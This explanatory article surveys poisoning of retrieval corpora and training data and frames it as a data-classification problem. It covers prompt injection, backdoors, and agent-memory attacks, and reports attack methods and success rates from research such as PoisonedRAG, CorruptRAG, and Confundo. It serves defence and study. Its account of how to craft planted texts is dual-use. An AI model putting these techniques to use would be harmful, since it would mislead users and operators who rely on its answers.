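# Treating retrieval corpora and training data as security-classified assets

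## What it means to classify what an AI system reads and learns from

Treating retrieval corpora and training data as security-classified assets means labelling the documents that an AI system reads or learns from, then using the labels to decide who may see or change the documents and how far the system may rely on them. Hospitals and banks already label patient records and account files for similar reasons. One reason to extend the practice to AI systems is that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, base their answers on text from other sources, so anyone who can alter that text has some chance of altering the answers.

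Text reaches a model in two ways. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Later, when somebody asks a question, the software around the model can fetch relevant documents and give them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retrieval corpus is everything such a system can fetch from, including its search index and any notes it has stored for itself. If the system is an agent, it can also take actions such as sending email or changing a database, so a false document can lead to a wrong payment as well as a wrong answer.

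### One document through a retrieval system

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a file to an answer into six stages, the first two of which finish before anyone asks a question. The file might be a shop's two-page returns policy, stored in a shared folder, that gives customers 30 days to return a laptop.

A program ingests the file by copying it from the folder and extracting the plain text. It splits the text into chunks, often a few hundred words long, because a whole file tends to cover too many subjects to match any one question. An embedding model, a small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores the chunks and vectors in an index. Both are derived data, and if somebody corrects the policy in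 the folder, the old chunks stay in the index until the program runs again.

Then a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the retriever compares it with the vector *c* of each chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

score(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The retriever keeps the highest-scoring chunks, say five. Some systems reorder them with a slower, more accurate model. The software then pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt next to the question, and the model answers "30 days".

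The retrieval score measures how similar a chunk is to the question, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true. A forged policy that echoes the customer's likely wording can therefore outrank the real one. The system retrieves only a few chunks however large the corpus is, so a forger has to outrank only those few. This is why experimenters report the number of planted documents as well as their percentage of the corpus.

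### One document through training

The second document is a post on a public forum about securing a home router. A developer gets it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), lists the processing steps that follow. Software extracts the main text and drops the menus. A filter blocks domains already known to be malicious, one classifier keeps pages in English or Chinese, and another looks for prohibited content. The pipeline then removes duplicates and uses two specially tuned models to filter the remaining pages for quality. Only the domain filter depends on where the page came from, and no step checks whether the router advice is correct.

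Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the rest of the path unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data along with the model. They drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated some text according to its quality, so a post that scores well may appear more than once. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of the post from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which is the sum of −log *p*(token | preceding tokens). Afterwards the post remains only as a slight change spread over billions of weights, so nobody can open the weights and delete it the way the shop can delete its policy.

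Pretraining of *Olmo 3* used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents. Fine-tuning followed, with worked examples to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems on which the model earned a reward for a good answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes training that starts with plentiful, low-quality internet text and later uses a small quantity of high-quality human writing. If somebody rewrites the router post as a worked example, it could appear again at that late stage, where it would make up a much larger share of the data.

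### Who can write

Read access is the ability to obtain a document's content, and write access is the ability to change a document or add a new one. Folder permissions are a poor guide to who has either, because a pipeline gives a kind of write access to everyone whose text it takes in, and a chatbot gives a kind of read access to everyone who is allowed to question it.

| Point in the pipeline | An outsider can | An employee can | An agent can |
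|---|---|---|---|
| Files the system ingests | Send a support ticket or attachment, or publish a page that the system fetches | Edit the policy in the folder | Save a summary into the folder |
| Index and stored memory | Tell an agent something false that it then stores | Alter chunks directly, as an administrator | Write notes for its own later use |
| Pretraining text | Publish or edit a page before the crawl | Alter the stored dataset | Publish generated text on the web |
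| Fine-tuning examples | Write answers or ratings as a contractor | Choose and edit the examples | Generate synthetic examples |

For the memory row, Xu and colleagues list three published attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to steer its later retrieval, plans or actions. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, adds risks that arise outside the organization. An attacker may change data at the supplier or in transit. A supplier may also train a model on bad data and deliver the finished model, so the customer never sees the documents.

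A retrieval system's exposure depends a good deal on its design. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the conventional design as a fixed corpus, where the operator knows the sources in advance, few people have write access, and each question usually triggers one search. An agent that searches the live web has none of these protections.

### Poisoning, prompt injection and leakage

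Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a system that retrieves it or trains on it behaves as an attacker wants, though usage varies. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for training data and treats control over documents that a model reads at run time as a separate capability. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers only retrieval, use "knowledge poisoning" for malicious content planted where a system will later fetch it. OWASP uses "poisoning" for both training data and the data that software adds to a prompt. The wider sense suits an organization that has to decide what to label, since the same support ticket may be in the search index this week and in a fine-tuning set next year. OWASP argues that a repository deserves the same protection as training data because both control what the model does.

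Poisoned training data sometimes spoils a model's answers to ordinary questions, which OWASP calls sabotage. It can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. OWASP's example is a fraud detector that approves any transfer of one particular amount. Normal testing tends to expose sabotage but miss backdoors, because testers have no reason to try the trigger and cannot read the model's weights as they would read code.

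Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which NIST traces to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Suppose somebody adds a line to the returns policy telling the assistant to forward the customer's order history to an outside address. The line is an instruction, not a false claim about returns, and the attack works if the model follows it. Now suppose the intruder only changes the return period from 30 days to 90. The model accurately reports the altered policy, and a filter that searches for injected commands finds nothing because the document contains none. More generally, Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injections or training models to behave better can limit harm once text reaches the model, but does not by itself keep a poisoned document out of the corpus.

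Data leakage is the release of information that should have stayed in the system, and unlike poisoning, it needs no write access. A person with permission to ask questions may get the system to repeat passages from files they could not open, or may work out whether a certain record is in the corpus. Leakage and poisoning can combine, as with the forwarded order history, a leak that began with an edit. But an organization prevents leaks mainly by limiting who can read the data, and poisoning mainly by limiting who can change it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues sorted, 42 cover attacks that plant material before retrieval and 16 cover attacks that extract private knowledge. These counts show where researchers have looked, not how often either kind of attack happens to a working system.

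### Secrecy and trust

Ordinary data classification developed mostly out of concern about leaks. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a NIST draft by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023), defines it as the process by which an organization characterizes its data with persistent labels so that it can manage the data properly. Its examples are "protected health information", "personally identifiable information" and "financial records". The draft covers any scheme an organization chooses, not only government security classifications. Labels matter because they carry duties. In one example, the label obliges the organization to encrypt the data, check it for tampering, admit only one group of users and keep it for at least two years.

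In *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) tried out commercial tools that find and label unstructured data such as documents and emails. They warn that organizations may not know where all their data is, but their demonstration avoided this problem because the tools searched invented files in a known network location. It also did not test the protections that should follow from a label, so it provides decent evidence that software can attach labels but little evidence about what the labels achieve.

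Most such labels record a secrecy grade, which reflects how much harm disclosure would do and therefore who may read the data. Because data can be poisoned, it also needs a trust grade, which records how far anyone may rely on it and therefore what it may influence. Security texts call this trust property integrity. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other US and foreign agencies, quotes an intelligence-community definition of integrity that includes "the degree to which data can be trusted due to its provenance". For data in transit, the same definition uses integrity more narrowly to mean that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly.

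A single scale from "public" to "secret" cannot properly describe both how harmful a document would be to disclose and how reliable it is as a source. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain told Pierre-Louis that he had published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating. He ranked himself first, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. The page was already public, so disclosing it could harm nobody, and a checksum would have confirmed that it was exactly what Germain wrote, but it was worthless as a source. A payroll file, by contrast, is accurate and damaging to disclose.

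The stunt is limited evidence. Hardly anyone else had written on the subject, and a Business Insider reporter who tried to take the title with her own page failed. Germain guesses that other pages, including his BBC article debunking the claim, had by then given his version more weight. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, although Google says it was already enforcing those rules.

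The usual proposed basis for a trust grade is provenance, a record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. The NSA guidance recommends keeping that record in a cryptographically signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them.

### Three strengths of the proposal

The mildest version of the proposal grades only internal corpora. A company labels the folders, wikis and ticket systems its agents search by trustworthiness as well as secrecy, but does not label the open web or the training data of the models it buys. The main objection is that the unlabeled sources are the ones strangers can most easily write to.

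A stronger form of classification has the organization grade and trace everything it ingests, including web pages, suppliers' datasets and text written by other models. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile takes a similar approach. According to the National Law Review, it urges organizations to keep inventories of their datasets and to verify the provenance of training and input data as rigorously as they would for software and hardware. But even a perfect record of origin does not guarantee that a document is true, a limit that the NSA guidance acknowledges for signed metadata on media files.

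The strictest form of classification bars agents from reading or learning from anything unvetted. The NSA guidance comes close to this for web-crawled datasets, advising organizations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use them until some trust infrastructure exists. The main objection is scale. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 34,000 years to get through the pretraining text of *Olmo 3*, and the guidance calls automated filtering of such quantities "a best-effort endeavor".

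## Estimating how few documents can poison a retrieval system

How much control an organization needs depends partly on how much text an attacker has to plant. Measuring that amount as a percentage of the corpus is misleading, because a planted text only needs to rank among the few chunks that the system retrieves for one question.

Suppose the system passes the top *k* chunks to the model, and let *t*(*q*) be the score of the *k*-th best clean chunk for question *q*. A single planted text *p* reaches the model if

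score(*q*, *p*) > *t*(*q*).

Adding a million documents about other subjects does not change *t*(*q*), but adding a few good documents on the question's subject may raise it. Researchers therefore count the poison budget per targeted question, so a budget of five means five planted texts for each answer the attacker wants to control.

### What a planted text has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its standard form. Its analysis has held up better than its success rates, which are best read as historical results because the work was first posted in 2024 and the models tested are now several generations old.

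Zou and colleagues derive two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must rank among the top *k* results for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when given only that text. These conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeated the question would rank very high but contain no false answer, while a persuasive false paragraph might rank too low to reach the model. The planted text therefore joins two pieces, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer in ordinary prose. A language model writes the second piece and tries again if the text fails to produce the false answer. On average, it needed fewer than three attempts.

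On one question set, Natural Questions, the attack worked best when the planted text contained both pieces. The question-like piece alone was always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. With the false paragraph alone, about half of the planted texts reached the top five, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. With both pieces, it succeeded on 97%. On another set, HotpotQA, the false paragraph alone succeeded every time. So an attacker sometimes needs only a fluent false paragraph on the right subject, which a reviewer looking for strange text would not notice.

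### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own corpus, and picked 100 questions from each that had a short factual answer. GPT-4 invented a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five. They then gave the same questions to a chatbot built on a much larger corpus, a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia cut into 21,015,324 passages. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model:

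| Question set | Source of its corpus | Texts in its corpus | Attack success rate | Success rate with 21 million passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 97% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages found through Bing | 8,841,823 | 91% | 94% |

The Natural Questions corpus grew almost eightfold, but the attack still used five poisoned documents per question and its success rate barely changed. This is the best direct evidence for counting poisoned documents per question rather than as a share of the corpus. The share for one question fell from about two in a million to about two in ten million, which would have wrongly suggested a weaker attack.

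The table gives results for the black-box attack, in which the attacker could not read the corpus, query the answering model, or see or query the retriever. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models. In the white-box attack, the attacker also had the retriever's weights, as anyone would if the operator used a publicly released retriever, and could tune the wording against them. Success rates there ranged from 74% to 99%, no better overall. The attack also remained effective across three retrievers. Keeping the retriever secret therefore seems to give little protection against this attack.

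Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. This rule could overstate the attack's success, since it would count an output that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. When they judged the outputs by reading them, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps before answering, at rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets.

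An operator who checked accuracy on a broad set of questions would probably have missed the poisoning. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system, it retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### From five texts to one

When an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the planted texts usually fill the whole context. The model then has nothing true to weigh against them, so the headline result says little about a contest between true and false documents. An appendix to the preprint, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), fills the gap by fixing how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The black-box success rates were:

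| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted text among four clean ones was enough to poison the answer about half the time. A majority vote would put that figure near zero, but many clean texts are only loosely related to the question and do not contain the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five texts were truly relevant.

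CorruptRAG is an attack designed to work with a single poisoned text. That text must compete with any correct texts the system retrieves alongside it, so it mentions the correct answer and calls that answer outdated. This exploits language models' tendency to prefer information that looks recent. One version of the attack fills in a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the result as natural prose. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

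The tests used the same three question sets, with 100 questions from each, and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. Every attack in the comparison could plant only one text per question:

- CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the version, question set and model.
- A planted command telling the model what to answer, which is prompt injection, succeeded on 64% to 95%.
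- PoisonedRAG, cut from five texts to one, succeeded on 48% to 83%.

CorruptRAG sometimes outperformed prompt injection only slightly, as on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, where the success rates were 98% and 95%. The more important difference is that CorruptRAG's text contains only a false claim, with no command. A detector built on a language model caught 95% of the injected commands but 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. Retrieving more texts did not help much either, as Zhang and colleagues report similar success rates when the number rose from five to 30.

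A newer attack, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), takes the same approach further by planting one document that tells a story of how the accepted answer was overturned, with invented events and invented endorsements from several authorities. It succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions and matched or beat the strongest rival attack in every comparison, by at most 11 percentage points. The four models answering the questions were small, with at most 8 billion parameters each.

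The corpora in the main tests were also tiny. Lu and colleagues kept only the clean passages linked to the sampled questions, which left between 115 and 127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. The success rate was lowest on MS-MARCO, the largest of the three, but the questions also differ, so corpus size may not be the reason. Even so, the attack never tests retrieval while constructing its document, so the document probably benefits when most competing passages are missing. *ToxicRAG* is decent evidence that a single narrative can persuade a small model, but weak evidence that the narrative would be retrieved from among millions of texts.

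### What correct documents do to the budget

All these budgets assume a certain amount of competition from the truth. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied that competition. The lead author, Baolei Zhang, also led the CorruptRAG work. The team ran 13 attacks on five question sets, using GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and retrieving five texts. They then repeated everything after adding either five or 30 correct texts for each targeted question. On Natural Questions, the success rates of four black-box attacks were:

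| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

These results, even those for CorruptRAG, come from attacks that planted more than one text. On HotpotQA, several attacks have a perfect retrieval score, which is possible only if the attacker planted five texts, as many as the system retrieved.

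PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is well below the 97% its inventors reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the model used to write the planted texts. They had used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and the success rate rose to 84% when they switched to GPT-4.1. They estimate that running the attack on Natural Questions costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1. Neither sum would deter a motivated attacker, so defenders should probably plan for the higher success rate.

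Very little text caused the drop from the first column to the second. Adding five correct texts for each of 100 questions enlarged a corpus of 2.7 million texts by about 0.02%. Those 500 texts weakened PoisonedRAG far more than the 18 million extra passages in the Wikipedia test did, because they competed with the poisoned texts for the same questions.

However, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the added correct texts and put the target question at the front of each, the same retrieval trick the planted texts used. Much of the protection came from the correct texts crowding out the planted ones. The share of PoisonedRAG's texts that reached the top five fell from 96% to 48%, and for the template version of CorruptRAG it fell from 86% to 7%. A company's five ordinary wiki pages about returns would not match a customer's wording as closely, and the company would also have to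 know in advance which questions to protect. Redundancy would presumably protect a normal corpus less than it did in the benchmark.

On MS-MARCO, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 66% of questions after the team added five correct texts for each, and on 44% after they added 30. In the original CorruptRAG tests, a defence that supplied more correct material cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but left both versions of CorruptRAG at about 80%.

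The useful number for estimating exposure is how many correct texts the system already retrieves for an important question. In the unmodified Natural Questions corpus, it was usually one. It may well be one in a company with well-kept records too, since records managers try to keep a single master copy of each policy. That is sensible because old copies go out of date, but it leaves only one correct text to contradict a forgery.

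The choice of answering model made less difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test with ten models that were current in early 2025. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% to 76% of questions, and the template version of CorruptRAG on 82% to 91%. Prompt injection succeeded on 65% of questions with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on at least 83% with every other model. All ten models have since been superseded, and how far these rates apply to a current working system is a separate question.

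### Trigger phrases and agent memory

Counting planted texts per question assumes that the attacker knows the question. Some attacks instead target every question that contains a chosen phrase, such as a company's name. The same planted texts then work for any number of questions, so counting five for each question would overestimate how many the attacker needs.

Phantom, an attack from 2024, does this by shaping a text so that the retriever ranks it highly when the phrase is present. The text can then steer the answer or make the model refuse to give one. Zhang and colleagues tested the refusal version and found a 0% success rate on all five question sets. They had ranked texts by cosine similarity, which divides out the length of each vector. When they switched to the plain dot product, *q* · *c*, Phantom succeeded on 97% of questions in each of the three sets they retried. Without that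 division, an attacker can raise a text's score by giving it a longer vector as well as by matching the question more closely.

AgentPoison, also from 2024, targets the memory that an agent consults before it acts. The attacker searches for a trigger string that causes the agent to retrieve a planted record, which can make the agent call a particular tool. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to document retrieval, with the goal of making the model refuse to answer. It succeeded on 99% of questions from Natural Questions with the original corpus, but on 5% after they added five correct texts per question. They also tried several attacks on an agent with a store of 10,000 entries and found that methods designed for question answering transferred with minimal changes.

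Both attacks require more from the attacker than PoisonedRAG does. The attacker needs the retriever's weights and, for the adapted AgentPoison, the contents of the corpus. The trigger must also appear in a user's question, which is easy if it is a company's name but much harder if it is an odd string that an algorithm produced.

### Five hundred documents among two million

Suppose an attacker wants to control a retrieval system's answers to 100 questions and plants five texts for each in a corpus of two million documents. That makes 500 documents, or 0.025% of the corpus. With one text per question, it would be 100 documents, or 0.005%.

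An obvious check is to read a random sample. If the corpus holds *D* documents, *m* of them planted, and a reviewer reads *n*, the chance of meeting at least one planted document is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*D*)^*m*.

| What the attacker planted | Share of the corpus | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, five texts each | 0.025% | 22% | 12,000 |
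| 100 questions, one text each | 0.005% | 4.9% | 59,000 |
| One question, five texts | 0.00025% | 0.25% | 901,000 |
| One question, one text | 0.00005% | 0.05% | 1,900,000 |

At a minute per document, one person would need 200 hours to review a sample of 12,000 and would find about three of the 500 planted texts. This holds only if the reviewer recognizes every planted text on sight. If they recognize half, the sample has to double, and a well-written paragraph with the wrong date may not look wrong to anyone who has not checked the date. Detecting an attack on a single answer by random sampling would mean reading nearly half the corpus or more.

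Sampling by question requires much less reading. A planted text works by ranking near the top for its target question, so a reviewer can ask that question and read the results. Checking five retrieved texts for each of 100 important questions means reading at most 500 texts, compared with 12,000 for the random sample. The reviewer does not need the attacker's exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the system still retrieved between 70% and 100% of the planted texts, depending on the question set. However, the reviewer has to guess which questions an attacker would choose, and would miss a text that surfaces only when a trigger phrase is present.

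## Judging how far the laboratory results apply to a working system

In the experiments with the highest success rates, the attacker had several advantages at once. The attacker usually knew the exact question, the planted text entered the index in one piece, the system searched by vector similarity alone, and a fairly weak model wrote the answer. Newer experiments remove one or two of these advantages at a time. Success rates often fall, though an attacker who plans for the change can recover much of the loss.

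### Guessing the question

A real attacker may be able to guess only a few of the question's words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how many an attacker needs.

The experiments used two public test collections, SciFact (5,183 documents and 300 queries about scientific claims) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents and 323 queries about health and nutrition). Each query had five planted documents, and the search combined keyword and semantic matching. A query counted as exposed if at least one of its planted documents reached the top ten results. When the planted documents contained the whole query, exposure was 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. Planting one document instead of five barely changed exposure, which was 100% on SciFact and 89% on NFCorpus.

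In the more realistic test, the attacker had only a few of the query's meaningful words, picked at random. On 162 long SciFact queries, each with at least eight such words, exposure was 39.5% with two words (about a fifth of the average query) and 89.5% with four (about two fifths). NFCorpus is less informative here because its queries average only 2.5 meaningful words, so an attacker with two words often had the entire query.

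Four words are not hard to guess, since anyone who wanted to corrupt a shop's answers about returns would probably think of "return", "laptop", "days" and "refund". But Sung and colleagues measured retrieval and did not generate answers, so 89.5% is not an attack success rate. Even when the attacker knew the whole query, a relevant document stayed in the top ten for 55% of SciFact queries, compared with 66% before the attack, so the model would often have received accurate text that could counter the planted text. Both collections are also small, so fewer good documents compete with the planted ones.

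Since planted documents match the query unusually closely, Sung and colleagues tried a filter that rejects any document containing too many of the query's words, giving rare words more weight. With the limit at 95%, it removed every document that copied the whole query. The harm to ordinary searches depended on the collection. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the score for SciFact fell from 0.465 to 0.440, but the score for NFCorpus fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134, presumably because a good document can easily contain both words of a two-word query.

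The attacker can also get under the limit by copying fewer of the query's words. Documents with four of those words still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries and 22% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the limit to 40% cut those figures to 5% and under 1%, but also cut ranking quality to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search nearly useless.

### Cutting documents into chunks

Many attack experiments use collections of very short documents, so the system never cuts a planted text in two. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, tested four older attacks on a system that cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens and retrieved three chunks per question. They chose these settings because no others they tried gave more accurate answers on clean data. With Llama 3 8B as the answering model, the most successful older attack was AuthChain, which supports a false answer with invented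 experts or institutions. It succeeded on 54% of questions. Rephrasing the questions reduced the older attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%.

Hu and colleagues then trained a small language model to write planted text that survives this treatment. During training, their software cut each text at a random point and scored it by whichever fragment worked better, so the model learned to write text that works from either fragment. The software also tested each text against several phrasings of the question. The texts were about 30 words long, and planting one per question succeeded on 88% of questions. Rephrasing the questions reduced the attack's success by only 7%. Without the training for realistic pipelines, success fell to 59%.

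An operator who tests a system with an older attack and sees a low success rate may therefore be too confident. However, the 88% comes from questions about Harry Potter, such as which house now has the Quaffle (a ball in the books' invented sport). The answer depends on a single moment in one scene, so few other passages could contradict a planted one, and the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. This makes the test easier for the attacker than general-knowledge questions would be. But a company whose returns policy exists in only one file is in a fairly similar position.

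Hu and colleagues also hid their text in the code of a web page about a fictitious academic, with a setting that stops browsers from displaying it. A retrieval system built from the page could then answer only 2 of the 40 questions it had previously answered correctly. A reviewer who checked the page in a browser would have seen nothing wrong, so any review has to cover the text that the ingestion program extracts.

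### Combining keyword and vector search

Many systems combine vector similarity with an older keyword score called BM25, which rewards documents that share rare words with the question. In Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, the combined score for question *q* and document *d* is

score(*q*, *d*) = *α* · *v*(*q*, *d*) + (1 − *α*) · *b*(*q*, *d*)

where *v* is the vector score and *b* the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. Thornton tried values of *α* from 0.3 to 0.7.

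The attack plants two documents. A "sleeper" contains mostly legitimate material on a subject such as authentication, and a "trigger" contains harmful instructions, such as how to switch authentication off. Software changes individual words to bring the documents closer to the target question in vector space. Thornton ran 50 of these attacks on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Both documents reached the top five results in 38% of attacks with vector search alone and in none with hybrid search.

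Thornton then adapted the attack to raise the keyword score as well:

| Search method and attack | Trials | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved, and rarely retrieved for harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, original attack | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Hybrid search, original attack | 50 at each *α* | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid search, adapted attack | 25 at each *α* | 100% | 20% to 44% |

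Thornton concludes that hybrid search makes even the adapted attack harder, but the figures compared, 38% and 20% to 44%, are for different measures. On either measure, the adapted attack did better against hybrid search than the original did against vector search. The adapted attack also had an easier target, a sample of only 2,000 documents, and its 25 trials were five scenarios repeated five times. The experiment is decent evidence that hybrid search stops text tuned only for vector similarity, but not of how much it hinders an attacker who expects it.

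Copying the whole query into a planted document may be enough to get past hybrid search, because the copied text scores well on both keywords and meaning. Thornton found that adding keywords to the original documents failed against hybrid search in all 25 configurations tested, but Sung and colleagues poisoned a hybrid search by planting a single document per query that contained the whole query.

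A smaller test concerned the attacker's knowledge of the system. Documents that Thornton had written for other corpora were never retrieved from a network-security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents, but documents tuned with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second. Each case had only three scenarios, so the test illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

Retrieving more documents does not reliably prevent poisoning either. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) split a false claim across five documents, each containing only a weak hint of it, and tested 108 system configurations. On average, retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by about 8 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the rate by about 8 points, but poisoning that copy too raised it by 11, so a second source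 helps only if the attacker cannot write to it.

### Using a stronger answering model

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether better models resist planted text. They compared five attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of the three question sets in the PoisonedRAG experiment. The attacker knew each question and could plant one document for it.

Their own attack names the correct answer and explains it away. For a television season with 23 episodes, the planted passage gives the number as 24 and adds that earlier summaries had counted a two-part finale as one episode. Average success rates were:

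| Attack | Content of the planted text | Cheap models | Frontier models | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | Names the correct answer and explains it away | 83.5% | 53.2% | 30.3 |
| AuthChain | Cites invented experts or institutions | 73.9% | 49.3% | 24.6 |
| Prompt injection | Tells the model what to answer | 77.8% | 57.8% | 20.0 |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | States the false answer | 54.7% | 42.8% | 11.9 |
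| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | Calls the correct answer outdated | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 |

The cheap models were Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The frontier models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

These averages make the frontier models look safer than they were, because an attacker would choose whichever attack works best on the model in use. Averaged over the three question sets, the best attack succeeded 52% of the time on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash, 79% on GPT-5.5 and 94% on GPT-5.2. Resistance did not improve steadily with newer versions. DenialRAG succeeded on only 40% of questions with GPT-5.5, but CorruptRAG succeeded much more often on that model than on the older GPT-4o.

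Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but cannot tell from memory whether an answer has changed since. If that is right, the fall in the table probably overstates how well a strong model protects a company's private documents, because the test questions concern public facts such as episode counts, and no model has learned one shop's returns period from the web. The scoring follows the same lenient rule as the PoisonedRAG experiment, which biases the results towards understating that protection.

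The rates in the table are also for systems with no defence. One defence, AstuteRAG, has the model compare the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before it answers. It sharply cut the success rates of all five attacks on GPT-5.2, to between 4% and 12%. But on GPT-5-mini, DenialRAG still succeeded on 60% to 68% of questions. Because AstuteRAG relies on the model's own knowledge, it should also help less on subjects the model knows nothing about.

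Thornton compared five models on harmful instructions rather than false facts, placing both planted documents and five harmless ones directly in the prompt. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 8 each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Seven successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 70%, so the order of the first four models means little.

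In a separate measure, GPT-4o-mini judged the output unsafe in 13 scenarios with GPT-4o but only one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude apparently discussed the planted material without giving usable instructions. Safety training of this kind might not help against a false return period, because it looks harmless.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Public assistants provide the clearest cases of one planted page changing an answer. Thomas Germain needed write access only to his own website to plant his hot-dog ranking. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for Hula-Hooping, and when Pierre-Louis searched for them during their interview, Google's AI summary described two of them and their feats. Both pages had almost no competition. Germain says he found companies using the same method on health and financial questions, including reviews of a medical product that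 drew on a fake study.

Strangers can also plant false claims on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before formal review. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies in 2024 about "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by screens and eye-rubbing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT could then suggest the condition to people who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The claim may have reached chatbots through training as well as search, so this is weaker evidence about retrieval than Germain's pages.

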